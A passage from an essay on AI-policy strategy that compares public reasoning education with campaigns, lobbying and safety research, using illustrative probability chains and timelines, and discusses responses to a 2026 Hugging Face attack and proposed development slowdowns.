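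The 2026 attack probably prompted people who already understood AI, held the right jobs and had thought about the danger for years to act, though no one can know what would have happened without it. This fits the advocates' claim that an event needs a prepared audience to have an effect. But the audience that mattered most was a few thousand insiders, and preparing them didn't require a better-reasoning public.

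### From a lesson to a developer's decision

A programme to improve public reasoning depends on a much longer series of steps. Training must give people better judgement that lasts and carries over to new topics. They must then apply it to AI, and enough of them must put pressure on politicians. That pressure must lead to a policy that changes what developers do.

Suppose the chances of these five steps are 50%, 50%, 50%, 30% and 60%. The programme then changes developers' conduct with probability

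0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0225

or about 2%. None of the steps looks hopeless by itself. Targeted work joins the chain further along, so it has fewer steps left to fail. The table compares four kinds of work, again with invented numbers.

| Work | What it must achieve itself | Chance | Chance of the remaining steps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning course | better judgement | 50% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
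| Public campaign | attention to AI | 50% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Lobbying for a bill | a new law | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Safety research | a technique that works | 30% | 30% | 9% |

(The last step for the safety technique is that developers adopt it without a law.)

The order could easily change. If the campaign has only a 25% chance of getting people's attention, it does no better than the course. The comparison of time is more dependable, because delays add up along the chain, whereas probabilities multiply. If the course takes five years to have an effect, pressure takes a year to build, a law takes two years to pass and companies take a year to comply, the whole process would take nine years. A course begun at the end of 2026 would therefore change what developers do at the end of 2035. The campaign skips the first five years, so it would take four, and the lobbyist would need about three.

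Some people can skip nearly the whole chain. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. An engineer can write those messages in an afternoon, and Amodei says that after a few of them the companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job. He also thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low for others to copy.

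Dividing a plan into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost any plan look bad, and this calculation treats each step as a simple success or failure. Better judgement might also help at several points. A legislator who reasons well is more likely to pass a law that works, and an engineer who reasons well is more likely to follow it sensibly. These benefits are mostly a reason to train legislators and engineers rather than the public.

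The targeted routes also depend on one another. The lobbyist's 10% assumes little public pressure. If a campaign raised that figure to 30%, her overall chance would rise from 6% to 18%. So if a field put all its resources into the route with the best score, that score would soon change.

### Pressure without judgement

Advocates of better reasoning can fairly reply that pressure is useful only if it pushes in the right direction. The Hugging Face attack shows how easily one event can create pressure both to restrict powerful AI and to spread it. Many AI employees took it as a reason to prepare for a slowdown. Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations formed an alliance to develop open security tools, because Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones (Platformer). Both responses may be partly sensible, but a frightened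 public can't tell how much of each it needs.

The choice in Congress is just as hard, and a voter who knows only that she is worried has no way to make it. Amodei would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, and some safety experts say that Amodei's plan wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). From the other side, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his ideas outside Anthropic.

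Accounting for bad policies can change the result. Suppose a bad policy does as much harm as a good one does good. Suppose also that a campaign that frightens people without informing them leads to a good policy 60% of the time and a bad one otherwise, while better reasoners support a good policy 90% of the time. The campaign's 4.5% is then worth 4.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.9, and the course's 2.25% is worth 2.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.8. The campaign would have to lead to a good policy 70% of the time to match the course.

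That is a serious point in favour of judgement, but it doesn't show that the public needs a course in reasoning. Voters rarely write laws. They mostly decide how much politicians care about an issue, while officials, experts and lobbyists argue over the details. A campaign can raise its 60% by asking for one specific law that competent people have checked, which takes weeks. Raising it by improving the electorate's reasoning takes decades, and the decision about speed limits may come in 2027.

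### What if the alarm is false?

Pressure can also collapse. In 2023, just after leading scientists and company heads signed statements about extinction, some people who shared their worry feared that this success had come too early. If 2028 arrived without a catastrophe, the warnings might look silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on them might refuse to listen again. That would be disastrous if the real danger was only then beginning.

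Others replied that even if AI advanced slowly, it would keep astonishing people, so nobody would think the warnings absurd. The events of 2026 support this reply so far. But impressive technology that does no great harm may strengthen the critics' case, since people will enjoy its benefits and remember who wanted to delay them.

Good reasoning would help here, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose a voter trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2028, and the other gives 2%. The date passes quietly. The first forecaster had given that outcome a 70% chance and the second 98%, so the voter's trust in the first should fall from 50% to

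0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.98) = 42%

If 2028 passes without a disaster, a voter who heard only "disaster by 2028" will stop listening, while one who understands probability will become slightly more sceptical but keep paying attention.

Campaigners can get much of this benefit without teaching anyone probability. They can say that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and ask for measures that would still make sense if it came late. For example, requiring developers to report serious incidents is useful whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045. Campaigners have a motive to leave out the uncertainty, because urgent messages get more attention. A group that cares about the next ten years will therefore sometimes have to accept less attention this year.

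### Time for slower work

A successful slowdown would give slower programmes more time to work. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability. He wanted companies to use the time mainly for safety work, including better monitoring and testing and learning what happens inside their models (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*). He also wanted more time for public deliberation.

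The earlier worked example shows that a slowdown helps slow work most when that work already had some time. If a two-year slowdown moves transformative AI from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030, the slow programme still achieves nothing, because its five-year lag lasts until the end of 2031. The fast programme rises from 25% to its maximum of 33%. If the slowdown instead moves AI from 2035 to 2037, the slow programme rises from 27% to 40%.

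So far the world has gained much less than two years of delay. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks and applies to one model. If Congress imposed the 90-day wait, the delays would add up to about a year after four successive models, assuming companies didn't make up the time elsewhere. Two years would be enough to repeat an adult course several times, hold many weekends of discussion, or pass another law like California's. It would do little for schools, because England's new lessons don't begin until September 2028.
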